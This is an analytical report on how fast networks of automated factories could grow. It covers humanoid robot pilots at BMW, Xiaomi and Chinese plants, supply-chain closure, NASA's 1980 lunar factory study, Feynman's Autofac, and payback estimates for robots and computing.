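Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid the need for fixtures by building machines that can see, learn new jobs and work in buildings designed for people. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks roughly human and works autonomously in such buildings, with or without legs. By that definition, about 7,000 were sold for professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutions and companies that wanted data for training AI models bought many of them. Carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of robots per plant.

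The table gives the most specific factory results from 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of them come from the companies involved, as reported in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

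| Robot and plant | Task | Time per cycle | Success rate | Reported running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in South Carolina | Placing sheet metal for welding | About 50 seconds on average | Not given | About 1,250 hours | Market Business News |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng wheel-bearing plant | Loading parts | 35–40 seconds; a skilled person takes about 15 | Above 98% | About 1,000 hours | City News Service |
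| Xiaomi humanoid, its car factory | Fitting fasteners | Target of 76 seconds | 90.2% in March 2026, 98% by July | Three hours in March | Playtech |
| G2, an electronics plant | Tasks on a production trial | About 13 seconds on average | No errors in 2,283 tasks | Eight hours | Xinhua |
| G2, a seat-belt parts line | Tapping holes in aluminium | 12.9 seconds at best; a worker took about 18 | Not given | Not given | Xinhua |
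| Aitu, garment factories | Separating pieces of fabric | Not given | 97%, for one fabric and product type | Not given | Xinhua |

The Kuavo robots take more than twice as long as a skilled worker. The G2 was faster than the worker it replaced, and at its best speed it would make 40% more parts an hour. But repeatedly tapping the same hole suits a machine, and fixed robot arms are often even faster. City News Service reports cycle times as short as 10 seconds for fixed arms in general. Humanoids, however, adapt more easily when a small manufacturer switches to another part.

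A 98% success rate means one failure in every 50 attempts. At 40 seconds a cycle, a robot fails about once every 33 minutes, and a workshop with 15 such robots has a failure about every two minutes. If a person needs a minute to deal with each one, failures take up nearly half of that person's time. The 15 robots do as much loading as five or six people, so the labour saving could still be large. But the workshop couldn't run overnight without people unless the robots could deal with their own failures.

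The G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, which is encouraging, but the run was too short to establish that it almost never fails. A robot that makes an average of one error per 1,000 tasks would have about a 10% chance of doing the same.

BMW's pilot provides the best evidence of sustained work. The Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 parts over about ten months, working roughly six hours per working day, or about one shift. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions. Volný's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on carmakers' trials, says the robot did only one task throughout, in a prepared area, while the people around it moved between jobs and dealt with whatever went wrong. It adds that carmakers publish almost no direct speed comparisons between humanoids and people, so the BMW figures are better evidence of endurance than of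 productivity.

ZhaoFeng's running time is harder to interpret because the 1,000 hours could be a total for all 15 robots or the time each one worked. The robots made about 60,000 parts. If the hours are a total, each robot made about one part a minute, which makes sense, but worked fewer than 70 hours in a year. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it handled only about four parts an hour. Either way, the robots were idle for most of the year.

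The robots couldn't hold the bearings steadily at first. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps, and people had to adjust their grip and software repeatedly. City News Service also reports that humanoids are not expected to assemble wiring harnesses, weld or paint in car plants for at least another eight years. Fixed robots already weld and paint cars, so the forecast matters mainly for the wiring. Lou Lingtong, general manager of Aitu, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

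Progress has been quick, however. Xiaomi's failure rate at fitting fasteners fell from 9.8% to 2% in about four months, if the two tests were comparable. Another fivefold reduction would bring it to one failure in 250. Assessments of humanoid robots from even a year ago may therefore be badly out of date, and there is little evidence for claims that the robots will never be able to do particular tasks.

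Xiaomi's latest result is closer to a demonstration than a production record. In November 2026 the company released a video of humanoids sorting centre-console panels over a shift of about eight hours, and said the robots kept up with the line and corrected some errors themselves. The footage is sped up as much as a hundred times in places and isn't continuous. Playtech notes that Xiaomi didn't publish how many parts the robots sorted, how often they failed or how often people intervened.

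Trade fair demonstrations need the same caution. At the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai in 2026, robots inserted optical modules, plugged memory cards into running servers and lifted heavy loads. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a Shanghai factory already uses the memory-card system. This system matters more for automated growth than the other exhibits, since servers run the AI models that control robots. But it automates only one step in building a server, and its maker specialises in robot arms rather than humanoids.

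### How many robots factories use

Ordinary industrial robots still do nearly all of the robotic work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000, or 59%, and the United States was second with almost 38,500. The number in use rose by 9%, or roughly 410,000, to 5 million, so about 190,000 of the new robots replaced old ones that left service. At that growth rate, the number in use would double in about eight years.

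Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In November 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152, with the highest densities in South Korea (1,066), Singapore (873) and Germany (469).

Comparisons of robot density over time are unreliable because density depends as much on the number of employees as on the number of robots. China's density was once widely quoted as 470, the figure Lam uses. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave 166 for 2024, because China's statistics office had updated its employment data. The published world average also fell, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, most likely because of the Chinese revision. South Korea's figure has since dropped from 1,220 to 1,066, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots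 in 2025, so its data may have changed too.

Density also doesn't measure the share of work that robots do. It counts a robot that runs all week the same as one that runs for an hour a day, and it leaves out conveyors and automatic machine tools. A factory with 100 robots and 1,000 employees could double its density by dismissing half the employees, even if its output also halved. Still, density gives a rough idea of how far factories are from full automation. The world's factories employ about 66 people for every robot, and South Korea's employ about nine.

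## Listing what a network of automated factories must contain

In January 1981 FANUC opened a plant in which robots made other robots, unattended for one or two of its three shifts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the plant's cost as $38 million and its expected first-year output as $70 million of robots and other electronic equipment. The plant couldn't have built a copy of itself, even though its expected output would equal its cost in about six and a half months. The $70 million includes the price of everything the plant bought from suppliers, and a second plant would also have needed a building and a power supply.

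An unmanned robot factory can speed up only until its stock of motors runs out. It can double its output permanently only if the motor plants, and the smelters that supply them with copper, double their output too.

### The supply chain behind one robot

Each joint of a robot arm contains a motor, gears, bearings and a position sensor. The motor needs insulated copper wire and a core of thin steel plates with lacquer between them. Many motors also contain magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, which the manufacturer magnetises in a large coil that briefly draws a very strong current. Gears and bearings need steel hard enough to resist wear, so making them requires alloying metals, a furnace to harden the steel, and grinding wheels to give the parts their final shape.

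The arm's controller needs chips, which are made in plants that use extremely pure silicon, dozens of chemicals and some of the most precise machines in industry. The metals come from mines and smelters, and the smelters need electricity and heat-resistant linings. Power stations need generators, transformers and cables. Trucks and ships carry materials between these sites, and every site needs foundations and buildings, which take cement, steel and cranes.

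The chain doesn't go on forever, because different machines share many kinds of parts. A mining truck, for example, contains much the same kinds of motors, bearings and chips as the robot. Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for the list of parts to end. Suppose a machine has 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making them add r new kinds for each of those kinds. If the same ratio holds at each later step, the full list has 1,000 / (1 − r) kinds. That is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9, but the list never ends if r is 1 or more. The world economy has full closure, so the list must end, but nobody knows how small a complete set could be.

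### Closure by mass, by parts and by value

A single closure figure can mislead because it depends on what the analyst counts. The table describes a hypothetical 100 kg robot for which the network makes the items in the first two rows and imports the rest.

| Item | Mass | Number of parts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, housings and gears | 85 kg | 700 | $5,000 |
| Motor cores, windings and cables | 10 kg | 300 | $2,000 |
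| Precision bearings and magnets | 4 kg | 200 | $5,000 |
| Chips, sensors and circuit boards | 1 kg | 800 | $8,000 |
| Share made by the network | 95% | 50% | 35% |

The network has 95% closure by mass, but it can't finish a working robot if imports stop. Closure by mass is useful in space, where freight costs depend on weight. On Earth, closure by value better measures how much the network relies on outside industry. Neither figure shows which missing part would be hardest to replace.

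Space engineers call such imports "vitamins", small amounts of material that a system needs but can't make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes machines that build copies of themselves from 95–99% asteroid material and 1–5% vitamins. One probe carries enough vitamins for 3,000 copies. The paper counts this as full closure until the vitamins run out, which is an odd use of the term because copying then stops.

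Imports also have to grow as fast as the network. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that at 80% closure, a fifth of every new factory has to come from Earth. With 95% closure and a fixed delivery of 50 tonnes a year, a network could add at most 1,000 tonnes a year however large it became, so it would grow linearly instead of exponentially.

A network on Earth could at first buy its chips instead of making them. If it started by buying 0.1% of the world's chips and doubled every year, after ten years it would need as many chips as the world makes today. From then on it could grow no faster than the chip industry, so the network would have to include chip plants well before then.

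### NASA's lunar factory

Participants in NASA's 1980 summer study designed a factory to need almost nothing from Earth. It begins as a 100-tonne "seed" that unpacks itself on the Moon over a year and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components in each working year. Freitas and Gilbreath give the following masses for the seed's eight subsystems.

| Subsystem | What it does | Mass, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
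| Radio beacons | Help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt lunar soil into a flat floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and return the waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts, makes electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6.1–7.2 |
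| Computers | Schedule and control everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team assumed a copying time of one year, then estimated how much equipment would be needed to meet it. A seed that weighed 146 tonnes and still made 100 tonnes a year would take almost a year and a half to copy itself. Power is even less certain, with estimates from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because the solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night. The copying time is therefore two calendar years.

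The table also shows that growth depends heavily on when new equipment starts work. If every copy has to be complete before it can contribute, the factory doubles every year, and one seed becomes 512 after ten working years. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the factory grows continuously at a rate of about 1 per year, doubling every 0.69 years, and the total is 12,367.

To find out whether the factory could make all its own materials, the team listed the elements its machines would contain and the chemicals needed to extract them. They then added whatever was needed to make those chemicals, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. For example, hydrofluoric acid separates the metals in lunar soil. The fluorine for the acid comes from the mineral apatite, which must be treated with sulphuric acid, and the sulphur can be recovered from the waste. *LMF Chemical Processing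 Sector*, an appendix to the study, gives a final list of 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further chemicals. A factory able to extract all 84 elements that industry commonly uses would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

The factory has to process a great deal of soil to get rare elements. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of product is the element's share of the product divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction recovered. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron but only 0.00144% copper, and the study assumes 93% recovery. For a machine that is half iron and 0.5% copper, the factory needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to get the iron, but about 370 kg to get the copper.

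Full closure takes 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product with 18 elements and 2,984 kg with 84. With either set of elements, 90% closure takes no more than 14 kg. The team therefore suggested that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper than making it. The most likely imports were light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Copper is a much smaller problem on Earth, where mines can work deposits with hundreds of times more copper than ordinary rock. A simple factory on Earth would have low closure mainly because of the parts it couldn't make, and the NASA study is weakest on this point. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, says that proving the factory could make all its parts would take tens of thousands of hours of analysis, which the team didn't attempt. Instead, the team assumed that the average part weighs 0.1 kg, which gave about a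 million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. They then argued that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of them. One casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds all year.

That appendix covers only ordinary parts. It estimates 7 tonnes for a separate microelectronics plant, so the low estimate of 0.1 tonnes for fabrication can't include chipmaking. Even that 7-tonne figure comes from a 1980 personal communication, and today's chips are far harder to make. The study makes a good case that a factory could extract its own materials from common rock, but a much weaker case that 100 tonnes of equipment could also make its own electronics.

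### Factories that keep people and imports

Most later designs rely on some outside help. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) argues that a space probe could in theory copy all its systems, but its design brings circuits, power cables and the electrical parts of actuators from Earth. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that starts with equipment that can't fully copy itself and gains capabilities over about 20 years. People on Earth operate it remotely until it can run itself. The model ends with 156 tonnes of equipment if as little as 12 tonnes is sent from Earth, or as much as 40,000 tonnes if 41 tonnes is sent and manufacturing is faster.

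Shubov (2021) also gives up full automation in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*. His factory has a power station, a plant for extracting materials, a plant for shaping and assembling them, and a transport system. People on Earth would control a factory on the Moon through tens of thousands of computers, while astronauts would run factories farther away. The most complicated machines would come from Earth. He counts a factory as doubled when its mass, power and machine output have doubled, so it doesn't have to make an exact copy of itself.

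Shubov's most useful measure is the time a machine takes to produce its own weight in product. A steel-pipe machine or a plate-rolling machine running 20 hours a day takes about two days, and nut-making machines take 10 to 26 days. Since a piece of metal passes through about five machines and robots, he estimates that the whole process takes 12 to 20 days.

This calculation leaves out mines, smelters and power stations, so it does not show that the whole factory could double in 12 to 20 days. If the shaping and assembly machines made up a tenth of the factory's mass and took 16 days to produce their own weight, they would need 160 days to produce the weight of the whole factory, or longer if they had to wait for metal.

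The number of astronauts would also nearly double with each doubling, so labour would limit this factory almost as much as it limits industry today. To use it as a model of fully automated growth, a forecaster has to replace the astronauts with machines and add those machines to the mass that has to double.

### A machine shop that copies itself in five weeks

The engineer Carl Feynman proposes a much smaller system in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on LessWrong. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs 50 kg and holds robot arms and machine tools a fifth of the normal size. An AI system running mostly in a distant data centre controls it. After someone loads 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac would build a second one in about a month.

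Feynman starts with how long a machinist would take to build all the machines in a machine shop. He takes the price of the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which gives about a year. He expects this to overstate the labour, since the price also covers transport, marketing and profit. A professional machinist gave him a similar figure. He then makes three adjustments:

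Starting from one year, smaller machines cut the time to a fifth, working without rest cuts that to a quarter, and clumsiness doubles the result, giving a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

Shrinking the machines accounts for most of the difference between this estimate and others. Without it, the estimate would be six months. A cutting tool moving at its usual speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. A shop built at one-fifth scale produces only 1/125 as much material each time it copies itself, but 125 of these shops weigh the same as one full-sized shop, so together they produce their own weight five times as fast. Once there were enough small shops, they could build larger machines.

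Feynman acknowledges that electric motors and ovens don't scale down so well. Steel mills are even harder to shrink, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too fast. He guesses that the smallest practical batch is a cubic metre and that one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. The mill and the power stations would stay full-sized. An Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, so making a copy in five weeks takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours. Five weeks is therefore the time a workshop would need to copy itself if other industries supplied its steel, power and electronics.

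Feynman estimates that an Autofac needs 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else by weight. He got these shares by scaling down the consumption of the whole US economy, not from a parts list for the machine. Even if they are right, the remaining 2% limits growth. His plan has a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island after three years. At about 1 kg each, their "starter packs" of electronics and other non-steel parts would weigh a million tonnes, and production of the packs would have to double every five weeks to keep up with the Autofacs. If the packs' makers could double output only once a year, the Autofacs would soon be doubling only once a year too.

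Readers raised several practical objections. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but it still needed people for jobs that the reader said no available AI system could do. Typical examples were changing worn cutting edges and clearing tangled metal shavings. Another reader asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman replied that toolmakers knew how to make precise tools from less precise ones by 1840. That answers the question in principle, though the extra work would take time.

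His answer on cutting tools is less complete. He would replace the carbide that most shops now buy with hardened steel, which the shop could soften, reshape and harden again. A critic pointed out that this kind of steel also needs uncommon metals. The critic also argued that the whole economy already works like an Autofac and that its specialists use carbide and plastic because these save money, so restricting the choice of materials should make the system less efficient.

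Feynman answered that he wants the shortest copying time and will accept less efficient machines to get it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly concludes that closure favours simple designs and common minerals. But a network on Earth can trade with the rest of the economy, so it gains little from giving up carbide before it becomes scarce. Feynman expects the Autofac to be a large project that would take many years.

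### Designing plants that nobody enters

A plant with no people needs no canteen, toilets, car park or offices. Its vehicles need no cabs, and it needs only enough light for its cameras. Leaving these things out speeds up growth because the network has less to copy. Designers can also pack machines closer together or stack them, as long as a repair robot can reach every part that might fail.

A machine that runs all week instead of one 40-hour shift works about four times as many hours a year, so its cutters and bearings need replacing about four times as often. The plants that make tools and spare parts have to produce more to match, and a forecaster has to account for that when estimating the gain from longer hours.

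The simplest way to automate repair is probably to swap out the whole broken module and send it to a workshop, where robots have better tools and more time. This requires spare modules at every site and connectors that a robot can undo. Repair robots also break down, so other robots have to be able to fix them. NASA's 100-tonne seed includes 4 tonnes of mobile robots that do both assembly and repairs.

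Stocks of parts stop a fault at one site from shutting down the others. Suppose a product passes through 20 sites, each of which runs 98% of the time and fails independently. With no stocks between them, all 20 are running at once only 67% of the time. Enough stock to cover each stoppage can bring output close to 98% of full capacity. The control system therefore has to track parts across the whole network, predict shortages and decide which sites get scarce parts first.

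The network also has to share solutions among its factories. Feynman would let an Autofac ask a person for help and then pass the answer to all the others, since the human help per machine has to fall as the number of machines grows. But if the plants share software, a bad update could stop them all at once, and stocks of parts wouldn't help much.

### Drexler's case for specialised machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoid robots are a poor basis for a network of automated factories. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that they are clumsy, slow and costly (he cites a robotic hand priced at €110,000), and that factories already do most of their work with simpler machines.

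His main example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product, or a chain of a thousand simple devices could each make one motion and pass the product on. If each device cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, the chain would produce ten times as much for a hundredth of the cost, a thousandfold gain in output per dollar.

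Drexler chose those ratios for illustration, and the gain would be smaller in practice. Somebody has to design the thousand devices, and a jam in one can stop the rest unless there are buffer stocks between them. As with fixtures, only long production runs can repay the cost of the design. Drexler answers that AI will make design cheap. He thinks the crucial step is to automate the design and construction of production machinery, with each machine designed to suit the tools that will make it.

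He says the remaining work that needs human-like dexterity, such as assembling one-off machines, is the hardest to automate but the least important, because it is rare. That argument is sound for the cost of goods but weaker for growth. A network that doubles every year is always building new plants, so it regularly needs one-off assembly. If only people could do this work, it would limit how fast the whole network could grow.

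The two approaches are compatible. Specialised machines would make the motors, bearings and panels, while more adaptable robots, which needn't be humanoid, would install and repair equipment. An estimate that assumes humanoids do every job will probably overstate the cost of mass production, but one that includes only specialised lines will omit much of the construction and repair.

### A checklist for judging a design

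Freitas and Gilbreath give a procedure for finding gaps in a design. For each function, the designer asks whether the network can do the work at all, whether it can do enough of it, and whether it can do it fast enough to meet the intended copying time. If any answer is no, the designer adds machines and then checks whether the network can make those too. The table adapts their list of functions to a network on Earth.

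| Function | What the network needs | What designs tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Ores, smelters, process chemicals | Alloying metals and furnace linings |
| Making parts | Casting, cutting, hardening and winding machines | Tooling, such as cutters, moulds and grinding wheels |
| Electronics | Chips, sensors and motor controllers | Chip plants and the machines inside them |
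| Assembly and inspection | Production lines, robots, measuring equipment | Setting up the line for each new product |
| Energy | Power stations, cables and transformers | Power for the data centres |
| Transport and storage | Vehicles, roads, ports and warehouses | Stocks to cover stoppages |
| Construction | Site preparation, foundations, cranes, installation | Often the whole function |
| Maintenance | Spare modules, workshops and repair robots | Repair of the repair robots |
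| Control and design | Computers, software and production planning | Engineering work on new plants |

The most serious omissions are maintenance, tooling, chip plants and construction, all of which lengthen the doubling time. Construction equipment and chip plants add to the capital that has to double. If they are worth a quarter as much as everything already on the list, a doubling time of 12 months becomes 15. Tooling and maintenance use up output every year. If a network produces new equipment at a rate equal to its own value each year, but a fifth of that output goes to replacing worn parts, its continuous growth rate falls from 1 to 0.8 a year and its doubling time rises from about 8 months to 10.

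## Pricing the robots and computers that replace workers

A network of automated factories has to build its own workforce, so every job that a person does today becomes an extra piece of capital. The usual way to judge its cost is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its price:

payback time in years = price / (hourly labour cost × 8,760 × availability × speed − yearly running costs)

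Availability is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that the robot works. Speed is its rate of successful work compared with a person's, so failed attempts lower it. Running costs cover repairs, electricity and computing. A robot that wears out before the payback time loses money.

### Binder's six weeks

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder values labour at $30 an hour and assumes a robot that works every hour of the year. Its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so a robot that costs $30,000 to produce would pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder considers the wage conservative because it leaves out benefits, management and safety costs. He also assumes, optimistically, that the robot matches a person's speed and never stops for repairs.

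The table uses worse values for those inputs, first one at a time and then together. The running cost of $25,000 a year comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Case | Net value of a year's work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central case | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| Price of $100,000 | $263,000 | 20 weeks |
| Half human speed | $131,000 | 12 weeks |
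| 60% availability | $158,000 | 10 weeks |
| All three changes | $79,000 | 15 months |
| All three, plus $25,000 in running costs | $54,000 | 22 months |
| The same, with labour at $15 an hour | $14,000 | 7 years |

The price lengthens the payback time the most here, but only because it changes the most. Once there are running costs, speed matters more than price. In the 22-month case, halving the price cuts the payback time to 11 months, while bringing the robot up to human speed cuts it to nine months.

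Human help is also expensive. A half-speed robot does $15 worth of work each hour it runs, so one $30-an-hour technician for every two robots would cost as much as the robots' work is worth. Electricity adds little to the cost, because a robot that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses less than $900 of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The capital needed per worker replaced is the more useful figure for growth. Binder's robot does the work of more than four full-time employees, at about $7,000 per worker replaced. The $100,000 robot with half the speed and 60% availability replaces only 1.3 workers, at about $76,000 per worker. This increase is slightly larger than the tenfold rise in robot and computing costs that Binder tests. That tenfold rise lengthens his doubling time by less than a factor of two.

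### Computing for each worker

A data centre controls Binder's robots, which have no computers on board, and also does the work of engineers, planners and managers. To estimate how much computing this takes, Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought that a petaflop per second, or 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, was plausibly enough to match the human brain.

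A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 petaflops per second. It costs around $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. Since an employee works only about 2,000 hours a year, replacing one takes an average of 0.23 petaflops per second. One server can therefore replace about 130 workers, at a cost of roughly $3,300 per worker.

Binder puts the server's payback time at about a week. His figures imply closer to two and a half weeks if each worker costs $70,000 a year and the server costs the full $425,000, but both times are very short. A robot that works around the clock needs a whole petaflop per second, which adds about $14,000 of data centre to its $30,000 body. Including the data centre raises the robot's payback time in the central case from six weeks to nearly nine.

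Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold in each direction. If the true figure is a hundred times lower, computing costs only about $33 per worker. If it is a hundred times higher, a server replaces barely one worker, and each round-the-clock robot would need more than three servers, which would cost $1.4 million and draw 40 kilowatts. The robot would take five and a half years to pay for itself, and its body would be a small part of the cost.

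Carlsmith estimates what hardware could do with the right software, so the first AI systems able to do these jobs might need far more computing power. They might also need less, as programs built for one task often do. Binder argues that even if the first such systems cost as much as people, they would cost a fraction as much within a year. This depends on chips and software continuing to improve, which his growth calculation otherwise leaves out.

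### What humanoid robots sell for

Binder bases his $30,000 figure on the similarity between a humanoid's parts and a car's. The table separates the prices customers pay from those that companies and forecasters hope for or assume.

| Robot | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, child-sized | About $13,500 | Sale price |
| All Unitree humanoids, 2025 | About $23,000 | Average sale price |
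| Full-size humanoid from a large Chinese maker | About $50,000 | Current price |
| Tesla Optimus, full-size | $20,000 | Reported target |
| Robot in Binder's central case | $30,000 | Assumed production cost |
| Robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation | $100,000 | Assumed price |

The Chinese company Unitree has unusually good public data because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares in 2026. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that their average price fell by 72% over those years, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400.

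Much of that drop came from selling smaller robots. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* explains that Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size, and introduced the smaller G1 the next year. Comparable machines have also become far cheaper, but over a longer period. One of the first humanoids that the roboticist Ludovic Righetti worked with cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine costs about $50,000 today.

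Production may cost much less than these prices suggest. China Tech Bite's *Unitree Going Public* puts Unitree's 2025 gross margin at 60%. If its humanoids earn the same margin as its robot dogs, an average humanoid costs about $9,000 to make. But most humanoids don't yet do the work Binder's robot would do. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. A robot that could replace a factory worker might need much better hands, and the robotic hand Drexler cites costs €110,000 by itself.

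MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mass production to cut prices sharply. They apply the learning curve for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut the cost of a robot by 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, doubts that machines that have to lift real loads can get cheaper in this way. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he suggests an eventual fourfold reduction at most. Even that would bring a $100,000 robot down to $25,000, below Binder's central figure.

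### How long the robots last

Measurements of how long robots last are much harder to find than prices. In BMW's trial, the Figure 02 robot ran for about 1,250 hours, or 52 days around the clock. Binder's robot pays for itself after about 1,000 hours, so a machine that lasted only as long as BMW's trial would just break even. In the 22-month case, the robot has to run for about 9,800 hours to break even.

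Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. In continuous use, a wire would reach that number in about 33 weeks if it bent once a second, or in a little over three years if it bent every five seconds. This is a design goal, so it doesn't show how long the robots last in use.

A worn part needn't end a robot's life if another robot can replace it, but the parts still cost money. Suppose the robot in the 22-month case needs a new pair of hands every 1,000 hours, at $10,000 a pair. It runs for about 5,300 hours a year, so the hands would cost about $53,000 a year, almost everything it earns.

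### Why a quick payback doesn't mean quick growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the return on a robot to estimate how fast robots could multiply. A robot that works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year does $250,000 worth of work a year. After subtracting $25,000 in running costs, they put the annual return on a $100,000 robot at 200%, though their figures give 225%. If owners spent all of that return on more robots, the number of robots would double in less than six months. They expect the number to grow even faster at first, because the returns would attract outside money until the market was saturated.

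This calculation relies on today's wages, which would fall as robots competed for work. In the table above, halving the value of labour lengthens one payback time from 22 months to seven years. With Binder's cheaper robot, the payback time lengthens from six weeks to 12. If that robot lasted five years, it would cost its owner about a dollar an hour, including power and computing. Investment could therefore continue long after wages had collapsed, but payback times based on a $30 wage would no longer apply.

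Doubling the number of robots also requires doubling the lathes, buildings and power stations they use, and the owner of one robot doesn't pay for most of these. If many investors wanted robots at once, suppliers couldn't keep up. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

Davidson and Hadshar began with a payback time of five months, then tried to correct for the cost of building factories. They pointed out that a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the factory's cost is spread over many years of production. Suppose a $100,000 robot includes a $10,000 charge for a factory whose cost is spread over ten years. If the number of robots has to double within a year, new factories have only a year to earn back their cost, so the charge rises to about $100,000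 and the robot's price to about $190,000. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years.

These corrections lengthen Forethought's doubling time to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management then shorten it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than their comparison of what factories produce with what they cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a set of automated factories that takes two years to produce another set and puts three-quarters of its capacity into doing so. The doubling time is then about two and a half years, more than five times the robot's payback time.

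### Whether hands or control are the obstacle

Binder's case for cheap robot labour assumes that hardware is already good enough and that robots have mainly lacked competent control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He concludes that a capable AI system could also do skilled work with simple hardware.

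Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the hardware is a long way from ready. He says nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs. Factories still mostly use two-jaw grippers and suction cups. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. To show how much they matter, Brooks describes a test in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, but about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.

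Brooks also argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data. Video shows how hands move but not what they feel, and engineers have no established way to record and play back touch as they can sound. He thinks that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) repeats a prediction he first posted in March 2025, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

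Brooks's present company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids, but other specialists share some of his doubts. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* says that companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Rich Walker, who runs the robotic-hand maker Shadow Robot, told Smith in *Handle with care* that there is not yet an engineering science for working out what sensing a task requires.

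Some of the best evidence against Brooks comes from his colleague Benjie Holson, who set 15 household challenges for humanoids in September 2025. He chose many of them because he thought they would need better hands or a sense of touch. Within about three months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that these robots had no force sensors. They estimated force by using cameras near the fingers to see how much objects bent or squashed.

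Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. But he still sees reliability and safety as the main obstacles, because a robot that has learned to fold socks on one table may fail on another table in different light. Each step towards handling more situations seems to take about ten times as much data.

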